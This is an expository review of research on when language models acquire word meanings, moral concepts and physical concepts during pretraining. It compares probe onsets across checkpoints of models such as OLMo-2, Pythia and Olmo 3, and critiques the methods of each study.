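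Researchers can also study how a model represents words internally. A token's embedding is the list of numbers the model looks up for it before any other computation. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the distances between embeddings in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human ratings of word similarity. The match came close to its final level within about 10,000 steps, or 7% of Pythia's training. Embeddings of frequent words settled sooner, while those of rare words kept traces of their random starting values.

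In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) date the learning of meaning much later. They first tested word forms, for example by comparing the probabilities of "books." and "book." after "I love". Pythia models began to favor the correct forms by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50, and leveled off after 1 to 10 billion tokens. The models' representations of the same words began to approach their final state only after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. Olmo 3 followed the same order, and its representations settled at about 2 trillion tokens. The researchers report similar results for GPT-2 and OLMo 2, and conclude that models learn the forms of words well before their meanings.

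How similar a word's representation is to its final state shows how much it still has to change, but not whether it already captures the word's meaning. Papadimitriou and Prince found that embeddings matched human similarity ratings early and then kept changing rapidly. A moral word's representation could likewise be informative early on and still drift for most of training.

Models may also learn what a class of words has in common before they learn how its members differ. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) found this order in GPT-2 small for classes of verbs, such as the class containing "give" and "sell". If the pattern holds more widely, a model would first treat "betrayed" as a typical verb for what one person does to another, and only later distinguish it from "greeted". *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) disputes this interpretation, arguing that a learner storing only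 individual examples can produce the same pattern.

In at least one fully trained model, concrete words with related meanings cluster more tightly than abstract ones. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) measured this clustering in BERT, which had learned from text alone. Groups of concrete words scored 0.52 on average and groups of abstract words 0.34, on a scale with a maximum of 1. But a model could cluster "stone" and "brick" more tightly than "justice" and "mercy" even if it learned all four words at the same time.

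### Sorting the training text by word difficulty

If models learn words in a certain order, developers might be able to change that order by reordering the training text. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested how reordering the text affects training as a whole. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, divided into passages of 2,048 tokens. Some models received the passages in random order, while others received them sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words in them, from lowest to highest. They also tried sorting by word frequency and by variety of verbs.

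To compare the runs, the researchers computed 14 statistics for each checkpoint, mostly about the sizes and structure of its parameters, and fitted a statistical model that divided training into phases. Every ordering led to the same phases in the same sequence, and sorting mainly changed how long the models spent in each one. Sorting also made the training signal less noisy in the smallest models, but the differences between orderings were smaller in models with 410 million parameters.

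Developers can learn little from this about whether they could make a model learn a particular concept earlier. The phases describe the parameters as a whole, and Elgaar and Amiri did not measure when models learned individual words. Sorting also changed the kind of text a model received at each point. The passages with the lowest scores tended to contain code, structured data and specialized vocabulary, so the "easy" end of this curriculum did not resemble the way adults talk to toddlers. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of word difficulty from that of the text's source.

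### When the output lags behind the hidden state

Any date that relies on a model's predictions, including Chang and Bergen's, has a further problem. The model computes its score for a token *v* from two things that both change during training:

score of *v* = *h* · *w*ᵥ

Here *h* is the last hidden state and *w*ᵥ is the readout row for *v*. The score of the right word can rise because the hidden state carries more information about which word fits, or because the row has changed to express information the hidden state already carried. The prediction alone doesn't show which happened.

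He and colleagues measured how far the output of Pythia-6.9B lags behind its hidden states, using 320 short prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". At training step 512, a linear probe could tell from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model's scores favored the correct verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%.

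It is less clear how much of this delay comes from the readout. He and colleagues passed the hidden states from step 512 through readouts from other points in training, but none of the readouts they tried did better than chance. The hidden states may therefore have had to change before any readout could use the information. Tests on ordinary text give better evidence of a slow readout. Early hidden states of Pythia-1B often predicted the next token better through a later readout than through the readout from the same step. But the gain depended heavily on the language. For hidden states from step 256, the best readout lowered surprisal by about 3.7 bits per token in Thai and by less than 0.1 bits in English.

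He and colleagues also varied the readout's speed directly, training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how large an adjustment the readout received at each step. The slower the readout, the larger the early gap between what a probe could find and what the model's predictions showed. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. The finished models predicted text almost equally well. A technical setting can therefore shift a date based on a model's outputs without making much difference to the final model.

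This could affect the results on frequency. Each time a token occurs in training, the adjustment pulls its readout row toward the hidden state that preceded it, so a rare word's row gets fewer pulls. A model might represent what a rare word is about some time before it can predict the word. Surprisal would then make the delay look longer than it is. He and colleagues did not test this. The size of the lag in Chang and Bergen's models is also unknown, because those models used a single matrix for embeddings and readout, whereas Pythia keeps them separate.

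For simple sentences, the gap in Pythia-6.9B had largely closed by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, but it can last much longer for others. After prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the finished model identified the subject's number perfectly, but the model's scores favored the correct verb only 75% of the time. Probing a model for a moral concept can thus produce different results from testing its outputs, both at the start and at the end of training.

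### Word categories in the readout

He and colleagues also used probes to find when models learn broad categories of meaning. WordNet, a database of English words and their senses, sorts words into 45 categories, such as animals, feelings and verbs of motion. For each of the 35 categories with at least 20 usable tokens, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish the readout rows of its words from all other rows. These probes test words in isolation.

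In Pythia-160M, accuracy for the median category rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. All 35 categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. In the larger Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512 and the last at step 2,000.

Six of the categories allow a rough comparison between physical words (animals, artifacts and body parts) and abstract ones (cognition, feelings and attributes). All six became decodable in Pythia-160M within the same period of about 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the run. He and colleagues show the accuracy of each category only as colors in a chart and do not list the onsets, so the six can't be ranked precisely. Any ranking would be coarse anyway, because the period includes only four checkpoints. If the abstract categories came later on this measure, the delay was less than 1% of training.

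Some of the earliest onsets may have little to do with meaning. He and colleagues trained control probes on superficial facts about each token, such as its frequency, length and capitalization. These could already identify some categories early in training, and the main probes had a higher median accuracy only from step 512 onward. When the researchers also kept variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", from appearing in both the training and the test set, one category, nouns for relations, never became decodable. That category is abstract, but it had only 24 tokens from 14 words, so the failure is weak evidence that abstract categories are harder to learn.

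WordNet has no category for moral words and scatters words such as "fairness" and "betrayal" among attributes, acts and other groups. Nouns for motives might have come closest, but He and colleagues did not test them because only three tokens qualified. They also left out verbs of emotion, which had only twelve. A readout could classify "betrayal" as an act without separating good acts from bad ones. Probes on morally loaded and neutral sentences test that distinction more directly.

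## Probes for moral content at successive checkpoints

In OLMo-2 1B, a linear probe can separate sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones by step 1,000, about 0.05% of the way through the main stage of pretraining. This is weak evidence of a moral concept, because the loaded words alone are almost enough to tell the sentences apart. Detecting moral value that depends on context is a harder test. Probe accuracy on it rises more slowly and levels off by about step 9,000, or 0.5%.

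### Toxicity and fairness in Amber

In 2024, Qian and colleagues trained probes on Amber's checkpoints for five properties that they group as trustworthiness. The toxicity probe had to distinguish toxic from harmless statements about minority groups, and the fairness probe had to distinguish stereotyped from unstereotyped sentences. Two more probes covered truthfulness and awareness of privacy. For robustness, the researchers changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence and tested whether a probe could detect the change.

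A separate probe was trained on each of the model's 32 layers at each checkpoint, using the hidden state of the last token. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

These results can't date a moral concept precisely. Amber's first checkpoint comes too late to show an onset as early as the one for loaded words in OLMo-2 1B. A probe for "fairness" in the narrow sense used here can succeed by learning which descriptions usually go with which groups, even if the model has no representation of stereotyping as unfair. A probe for odd capital letters reportedly shows the same early rise, so the rise isn't specific to moral content.

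Qian and colleagues also started a new training run and saved checkpoints more often, to see how the hidden states change at the beginning. In a short first phase, the hidden states came to depend more on both the input sentence and its label, such as "toxic" or "harmless". In a much longer second phase, they depended less and less on the input but more and more on the label. The researchers interpret this as the model first fitting the text and then discarding details irrelevant to the distinction. A representation can therefore keep changing after probe accuracy levels off.

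### Four onsets in OLMo-2 1B

In a June 2026 study, Reblitz-Richardson compared four sets of sentence pairs at 37 closely spaced checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. The first set has the 240 pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted", which a language model helped to write. The second has 200 handwritten pairs in which moral value depends on context. The third has 210 pairs that differ in sentiment, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food". The fourth has 210 pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical, such as "She handed finished the report".

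| What differs within a pair | Lexical floor | Onset (step) | Mean accuracy at onset | Mean accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Moral value from context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Part of this order is uncertain. For moral value from context, Reblitz-Richardson randomly divided the pairs into training and test pairs in four ways. The onset came at step 4,000 for two of the divisions and at step 7,000 for the other two, which is later than the onset for grammar. The table lists step 5,000, where the average of the four curves crosses 0.70. The other three onsets each come from a single division, so their uncertainty is unknown. Repeating the measurement can also shift the numbers slightly. For loaded words at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson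 reports a mean accuracy of 0.760 in one analysis and 0.731 in another.

A probe by He and colleagues could already tell singular from plural subjects in Pythia-6.9B by step 512, which is evidence against models learning grammar last. Reblitz-Richardson's method makes grammar harder to detect, because averaging the hidden states over a sentence discards word order. "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report" contain the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by the traces that order leaves in the hidden states of individual tokens.

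The same averaging may explain why accuracy for both grammar and moral context levels off at 0.77. Either the model represents these distinctions imperfectly, or it represents them well and the probe can't recover them. Testing a larger model could help separate the two explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson had not yet run the context pairs on OLMo-3 7B's checkpoints.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the curves for loaded words and sentiment as abrupt and the other two as gradual. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn a word's associations all at once but has to learn gradually how words combine. The curves differ only in degree, though, since accuracy on loaded words took until step 4,000 to reach about 0.95. Jian and Manning also saw different linguistic behaviors appear abruptly, one after another, in GPT-2 small, so abruptness may not be specific to vocabulary.

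### How much the words give away

The four onsets follow exactly the order of the lexical floors. The easier a set is to separate by its words alone, the earlier the probe succeeds on it and, roughly, the higher its final accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson points this out and accepts that the order of the onsets can't show that a model learns moral words before moral context.

The baseline classifier gives more weight to rarer words, but it ignores word order and has no information about which words have similar meanings. It is tested on pairs it was not trained on, so it can succeed only if the same telltale words recur across pairs.

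The 0.70 threshold makes the problem worse because the floors for loaded words and sentiment are above it. A probe could reach the onset on those two sets by recognizing individual words, but it needs something more on moral context and grammar, where the floors are below 0.70. This difference alone may explain why the onsets are early on the first two sets and late on the other two. With only four sets, however, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24, so the match doesn't prove that vocabulary sets the order.

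Evidence from finished models makes the objection more plausible. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that the models' token embeddings correlate moderately with valence. A probe could use this correlation to tell "betrayed" from "greeted" even if the model had not combined any words.

A standard check would be to train the probe without any pair containing a form of "betray" and then test it on those pairs. Reblitz-Richardson describes this check but did not run it, arguing that the context pairs are a stricter test. We therefore don't know whether the probe at step 1,000 responds to moral offenses in general or to particular verbs.

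### Lying to protect and lying to humiliate

One of the context pairs contains the sentence "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Both sentences contain "lied", so a classifier that uses only words has to rely on "protect" and "humiliate". It can only guess if neither word occurs in its training pairs, but if "protect" has appeared in other sentences on the moral side, it can get this pair right while ignoring the lie. Such repetitions raise the floor for this set from 0.50 to 0.63.

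Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a transfer test, which makes repetitions rare. The 200 pairs fall into four groups of 50, each built differently:

- **Motive:** someone lies to protect or to humiliate a brother.
- **Target:** a man gives his last loaf to a hungry or a wealthy stranger.
- **Consequence:** someone keeps a secret to keep his sister safe or to keep her hurt.
- **Role:** a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

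The probe trains on three groups and then classifies the fourth. For the finished OLMo-2 1B, its accuracy averaged 84.8% and ranged from 80% to 91% across the groups. The average was close to the 85.8% it reached after training on pairs from all four groups. The classifier that uses only words reached 59.8% on the same task. The groups share a few words (for example, "protect" also occurs in one of the role pairs), but this overlap helps the word classifier too. The hidden states must contain something common to sentences about protecting a brother and freeing an innocent prisoner, even though few of the decisive words are the same.

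This is much better evidence than the onsets, but the gap between 84.8% and 59.8% could arise even if the model represented only the unpleasantness of one word in each sentence. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant words in almost any sentence, and a language model probably represents unpleasant words similarly. The word classifier can't use that similarity, because it treats every word as unrelated to every other.

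The pair about the loaf of bread counts against this explanation. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy", yet the generous act is the one toward the hungry stranger. If many of the target pairs are like this, a probe that tracked only pleasantness should do badly on them, but the probe scored at least 80% on every group. The distinction was also clearest in the middle of the network, in layers 8 to 10, after the model has had more layers in which to combine words. Reblitz-Richardson did not include a stronger baseline, which would be a classifier that uses similarity in meaning between words but not how the words combine.

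Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a sentence about a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner is labeled the moral one of its pair, although the judge is arguably taking a bribe.

On the transfer test, accuracy rose from 0.55 in the untrained model to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000. It leveled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000 and was still 0.83 at step 36,000. Most of the rise took place between 4 and 19 billion tokens, in a run of 4 trillion. Accuracy passed 0.70 by step 3,000, sooner than in the original test, which uses the same pairs and averages over all 16 layers.

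Whichever measure is right, the delay between loaded words and moral context is short compared with the whole run. Between steps 1,000 and 9,000, the model trains on about 17 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the main stage.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) offers a partial parallel for a shift from single words to something more general. It compares checkpoints of Pythia-1B and finds that some internal features first respond to particular tokens and later to groups of related words. This shift continued after accuracy had leveled off. But Jian and Manning's result for classes of verbs suggests the opposite order, so models may not always learn individual words first.

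### Six areas of morality

The loaded-word set has 40 pairs for each of six areas of morality: the five from Moral Foundations Theory that Ramezani and colleagues used for children's speech, plus liberty/oppression. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each area. By step 3,000, the probe for every area had reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. The authority probe reached it first, at step 1,000, and the loyalty, purity and liberty probes reached it last.

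The late appearance of loyalty would match children's speech, where words about loyalty are rare. But each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, and at step 1,000 the difference between authority and care was two sentences. Reblitz-Richardson treats the order in which the concepts appeared as noise. The results also depended on the neutral sentences. In an earlier version of the data, some of these accidentally had moral content, and the results for liberty were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed those sentences.

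Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a follow-up from August, asks how the six directions relate to one another. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (*w*₁ · *w*₂) / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had a single, general direction for moral offenses, and close to 0 if it represented the six areas as unrelated.

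Midway through the layers of the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the directions for different moral areas had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The similarity was positive for every pair, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The directions are therefore mostly distinct but overlap somewhat. Results were similar for OLMo-2 7B and for OLMoE, a model with a different architecture.

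Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and purity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this. The most consistent pairing was care with purity, which crosses the two groups. However, there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so no result could have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

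#### What the directions have in common

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether any six probes that separate striking sentences from plain ones would produce related directions. The test used six nonmoral probes, built the same way as the moral ones, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. All six separated their sentences perfectly, but the mean cosine between their directions was only 0.013, so the method doesn't create a shared direction by itself.

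However, the mean cosine depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. Each area of morality had its own matching neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six nonmoral concepts with one common set of 40 neutral sentences, the mean cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral areas.

The nonmoral probes are also a lenient control, because there is little reason to expect tense, formality and topic to share a direction. The six areas of morality, by contrast, are all kinds of good or bad conduct, and most of the loaded words are emotionally charged. A stricter control would use six kinds of unpleasant event that involve no wrongdoing, such as illness or storm damage. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study can't distinguish a moral component from a generally emotional one.

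The controls also don't include a set of physical concepts. We could use pairs such as "heavy" and "light" or "above" and "below" to test whether related physical properties also share a direction, and whether that direction forms earlier or later.

#### When the geometry forms

At the 37 early checkpoints, the mean cosine rose alongside the probes' accuracy, but it peaked at step 5,000 and then slowly fell.

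| Step | Mean cosine between the six directions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model lays out the areas of morality early, before the probes reach their full accuracy, and then gradually moves them apart. But the cosine between probe directions depends partly on how accurate the probes are. When a probe barely works, its direction is mostly noise, and in a space of 2,048 dimensions two noisy directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Part of the early rise in the cosine may therefore only reflect improvement in the probes. Reblitz-Richardson also reports the nonmoral controls only for the finished model, so it isn't clear whether the shared component was already specific to moral sentences at step 2,000.

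In an earlier version of this training curve, the mean cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at checkpoints whose step was a multiple of 5,000. The spikes came from the analysis, though they could easily be mistaken for sudden reorganizations in the model. Every probe starts from random weights, and Reblitz-Richardson had run the job in several batches without fixing the random seed. Fixing the seed removed the spikes and left the accuracy curve unchanged.

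The artifact shows why a probe's direction needs more checking than its accuracy. Each probe has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences, so many directions can separate the sentences equally well. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the sentences, the directions were fairly consistent in layers 6 to 15 but less so in the earlier layers. The table therefore averages the cosines over layers 6 to 15 only.

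#### Sentences written by a model

The 240 loaded-word pairs came from a pool of 1,200 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, starting from handwritten examples. A language model may describe offenses in more uniform and typical ways than people do, which would make the offenses easier to separate.

As a check, Reblitz-Richardson derived directions for OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. Again, the directions for all the areas were similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62 at one layer. But this analysis compared every area with the same neutral sentences, which also produced a high cosine between nonmoral concepts.

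The cosine similarity between each direction from the human-written scenarios and the direction for the same area from the model-written sentences is more informative. It ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Random directions in this space would typically give about 0.02, so the two sets of directions are somewhat similar. A close match was unlikely with only five scenarios per area.

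### Harmful requests in Olmo 3 7B

Exploratory work on harmful requests shows that vocabulary can badly distort a training curve. The researchers used seven kinds of request, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, with 1,000 training examples of each. They computed a direction from harmless to harmful at each of 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the untrained model to the finished assistant. To do this, they averaged the hidden states for one kind of harmful request at a middle layer and subtracted the average for harmless requests.

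They scored each direction by the probability that a random harmful request lies further along it than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores were very high even in the untrained model, which had learned nothing about harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and used different enough words to be separated.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test requests in new vocabulary. Early scores for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for violence and privacy violations stayed close to the maximum. The untrained model scored near chance only when the harmless requests were copies of the harmful ones, edited to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure. With these copies, scores rose during training, as one would expect. Paraphrasing the copies, which changed their sentence structure,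 brought back some of the high early scores.

Reblitz-Richardson's pairs avoid most of these structural cues because the two sentences usually differ in only a word or two. That may be why the untrained OLMo-2 1B scores only 0.59 on the loaded-word set.

The relations between the seven kinds of harm resemble those between the six areas of morality. Each kind partly shared a general direction for harm but remained distinct during training. Privacy violations stayed furthest from the general direction. Most of the change came within the first few thousand steps. But part of this pattern was already visible in the untrained model, so some of it must come from the wording of the requests. The seven kinds also changed almost in unison, which suggests that general changes in the hidden states mattered more than separate learning about each kind.

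### Evidence from other research groups

Reblitz-Richardson has published the sentence pairs and code for the June study, and its experiments took about six hours in total on a laptop. An independent replication would therefore take little work or compute, but none seems to have appeared. The most similar results from other groups use different methods.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They derived a direction for each of the five main moral foundations from about 200 short scenarios, and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. They also included scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral, which are a useful control.

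In all seven models that had not gone through post-training, the researchers could separate each of the five foundations from the social conventions. Some of the differences were small. The researchers report only that every result, taken from the best-performing layer in each case, was above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Authority was the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least. The study supports the claim that pretraining alone produces distinct moral directions, but it includes no checkpoints from during pretraining, so it can't show when those directions form.

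In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. They had the model continue descriptions of a character with a certain trait, such as an intention to harm people, and of a character with the opposite trait. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the two characters as the trait's direction. They counted a direction as formed if adding it to the hidden states made the model's text show more of the trait.

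By this standard, usable directions appeared roughly 0.22% of the way through training, and results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar. The direction for "evil" reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens. OLMo-2 1B has trained on that much text by about step 5,700, when its transfer accuracy on moral context is still rising. The similar timing may be a coincidence, since the models differ in size and training data. The method also works only on models that can already write coherent text, so the direction for "evil" may have formed before the researchers could detect it.

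None of the four traits that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied is physical, but humor at least is not a moral trait, and its direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. They suggest that "evil" emerges early because it is common and simple in online text, whereas humor requires skills the model is still acquiring.

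## Physical concepts and the comparison with moral ones

Nobody knows whether moral or physical concepts form first, because there is no matched study, and the closest comparisons give different results. On one pair of benchmarks, a model does far better on physical questions than on social ones, but on another benchmark most models do better on social questions. A study of features inside a model puts physics and philosophy in the same early group. Differences between the tests could explain all three results.

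### Grammar first, knowledge later

Most checkpoint studies treat physical knowledge as part of general knowledge about the world, which models learn more slowly than grammar. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) probed checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. RoBERTa learned linguistic knowledge quickly and kept it. It learned facts and common sense more slowly, and the results varied more with the domain of the text. Its reasoning abilities generally did not become stable.

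AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found a similar order across 34 checkpoints of Pythia models. Scores on two grammar benchmarks leveled off after about 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of training, while scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising to the end.

Some social abilities also come late. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave OLMo 2 checkpoints a false-belief test, which psychologists use to test whether children can track what other people believe. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the model has to predict where the first will look. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of pretraining, but it did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%, or 250 times as much text (the paper's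 figure of 25 times doesn't match its percentages). The grammar score then stayed stable, while the false-belief score fluctuated.

Some moral judgments depend on tracking beliefs, though this isn't itself a moral skill. A model that can't work out what a speaker believes can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Scores for belief tracking depend heavily on the wording of the test. At the end of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 56% of the time when the last sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is, and only 4% of the time when it said where she "goes to get" it.

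The late date also can't be compared directly with the onsets from moral probes, because it is based on the model's output, which can lag behind its hidden states.

### Physical and social questions on one timeline

AlKhamissi and colleagues used six knowledge tests, including one physical and one social. Each PIQA item gives an everyday physical goal and two methods, one of which would achieve it. Each Social IQa item describes a social situation and offers three answers to a question about someone's motives, feelings or next action. The researchers plot a curve for each test for Pythia, and list scores every 250 billion tokens for SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family.

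After 250 billion tokens, SmolLM2-360M scored 70% on PIQA and 35% on Social IQa. After 4 trillion, it scored 74% and 39%. (Three rows in between look faulty, including two in which PIQA drops to exactly 50% and then recovers.) Guessing would give 50% on PIQA and 33% on Social IQa, so a fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement over guessing:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, PIQA rose from about 40% to 48%, and Social IQa from about 3% to 9%. At face value, the model learned about objects long before it learned about people. With an onset threshold of 60% raw accuracy, physical knowledge would have appeared before the first checkpoint, and social knowledge would never appear.

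These dates depend on how hard the questions are. If the wrong answers in Social IQa are more tempting than those in PIQA, a model could know a good deal about people and still score close to chance. Adjusting for guessing corrects only for the number of answer choices. Replacing Social IQa with ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, would bring the content closer to morality, but the questions would still differ from PIQA's in length, vocabulary and subtlety.

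### Eleven domains in one format

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, avoid some of these problems by testing every domain in the same format. Each item has two contexts, C₁ and C₂, and two target sentences, T₁ and T₂. For example, Ali has a piano in front of him and turns left or right, and the targets say that the piano is now on his right or on his left. A model earns full marks if each target is more probable after its own context:

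*P*(T₁ | C₁) > *P*(T₁ | C₂) and *P*(T₂ | C₂) > *P*(T₂ | C₁)

A model that gets one of the two comparisons right earns half a point, and guessing gives an average score of 50%. Each comparison uses the same target sentence in two contexts, so a model gains nothing by assigning one target a higher probability regardless of context.

The researchers tested 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on 4,374 items, and asked people to rate the same sentences. The best model scored 80%, and people scored 95%.

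| Domain | Example of what an item tests | Average of 20 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude to someone is insulting them | 86% | 100% |
| Social properties | A dependable person is trustworthy | 84% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | Liquid pours and fabric folds | 82% | 91% |
| Social relations | The person who pays the salary is the boss | 76% | 99% |
| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more doesn't have enough | 73% | 99% |
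| Physical dynamics | A ball with a rotating speck is rolling | 71% | 83% |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68% | 98% |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves toward the ground | 67% | 91% |
| Material properties | Something you can see through is transparent | 67% | 92% |
| Physical relations | The object that takes up more space is bigger | 63% | 89% |
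| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, B is right of A | 62% | 96% |

The three social domains average 82% and the six physical and spatial ones 68%, whereas scores are higher on PIQA, which tests physical reasoning, than on Social IQa. The social items are also closer to morality than those in most physical-versus-social comparisons, because they include concepts such as helping, hindering, respect and trustworthiness.

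One possible explanation is that people rarely write down what everyone can see. Ivanova and colleagues note that text seldom mentions that bananas are yellow or wheels are round, and that an earlier generation of models did poorly on such facts, so they expected physical domains to be harder than social ones.

But the social items may also be easier to solve by association. "Rude" and "insulting" often occur in similar contexts, which gives a model a strong hint. "Left" and "right" do too, but that doesn't help it work out where the piano is. The researchers checked for such hints with a simple baseline that adds up a vector for each word in a context and compares the total with the target. Its results predicted which items were easy for the language models, but not which were easy for people.

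Differences between domains remained in a regression that controlled for word frequency, sentence length and item design, but their order changed. Material dynamics, a physical domain, became the easiest, ahead of social interactions and social properties, while physical and spatial relations remained the hardest. The regression didn't include the word-vector baseline, so associations between words could still explain some of the remaining differences. EWoK shows at most that some physical concepts are harder than some social ones, which isn't enough to rank the two kinds in general.

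The training text matters too. Phi-1.5, one of the smallest models in the study, did better than people on physical dynamics. Its developers trained it largely on text written by other language models.

All these scores come from finished models, so they measure how difficult the concepts are, not when models learn them. A model could learn a simple version of "left" early and then stop improving, or start learning "trustworthy" late and master it quickly. Nobody appears to have published EWoK scores by domain at successive training checkpoints.

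The BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train small models on about as much text as a child might hear, doesn't fill the gap. *BabyHGRN* (2024) reports EWoK results for each domain, but only for finished models. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the new models and the baseline all scored near chance on EWoK, so their results can't show much about the order in which models learn the domains.

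### Academic subjects inside Pythia-12B

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, put physics and ethics on one timeline by examining a model's hidden states instead of its answers. They gave Pythia-12B about 26,000 exam questions and kept the hidden state at each question's last token. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a hidden state using a few features from a fixed list. Their list had 512 features, and they allowed only one per question.

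Another language model labeled each feature based on ten questions that activated it. The researchers kept a label only if it reliably predicted which of ten further questions activated the feature. They then matched features to academic subjects by comparing the labels with the subjects' names. They assigned 17 features to physics, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Heat Transfer and Efficiency", and 28 to philosophy. Of the philosophy features, 12 concern ethics, including "Virtue Ethics and Morality" and "Ethical Dilemmas in Abortion".

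The researchers then measured what share of each subject's features were active at 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of all features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The largest increase was 56 percentage points, between steps 30,000 and 40,000 (roughly 63 to 84 billion tokens). It came just after a drop of 32 points. By the end of training, more than 99% were active.

Physics, philosophy, mathematics, economics and law followed the same general pattern, with a few features active from the first steps and most of the rest appearing after about step 30,000. History, biology, chemistry and business had no active features until about step 10,000. This division doesn't separate physical subjects from normative ones, since physics is in the early group with law and philosophy, while chemistry is in the late group.

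The early activity probably has little to do with knowledge of physics or ethics, because a model has learned almost nothing after one or two steps. The five early subjects have 12 to 28 features each, compared with 3 to 7 for the four late ones, so the early subjects had more chances for at least one feature to be active. The early subjects also all share one feature, "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", which none of the late subjects has. If that feature was active at the start, it alone would make all five subjects look early. Physics and philosophy share two more features, "Mathematical Problem Solving" and "Human Perception and Interaction".

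The later dates have a different problem, which is that they may fall well after a usable concept has formed. Sawmya and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the final checkpoint and applied it to the earlier ones, so a feature becomes active when the hidden states start to resemble those of the finished model. This could help explain why most of these features appear after step 30,000, while broad WordNet categories could already be decoded from the readouts of smaller Pythia models by step 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss other important changes in features.

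### The order in which models learn simple skills

A comparison of moral and physical concepts would be of limited use if every model learned them in a different order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that different models learn in a similar order. They tested ten models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, using about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. One simple task is turning "run" into "running", which becomes a composite task when the model must also capitalize the result as "RUNNING".

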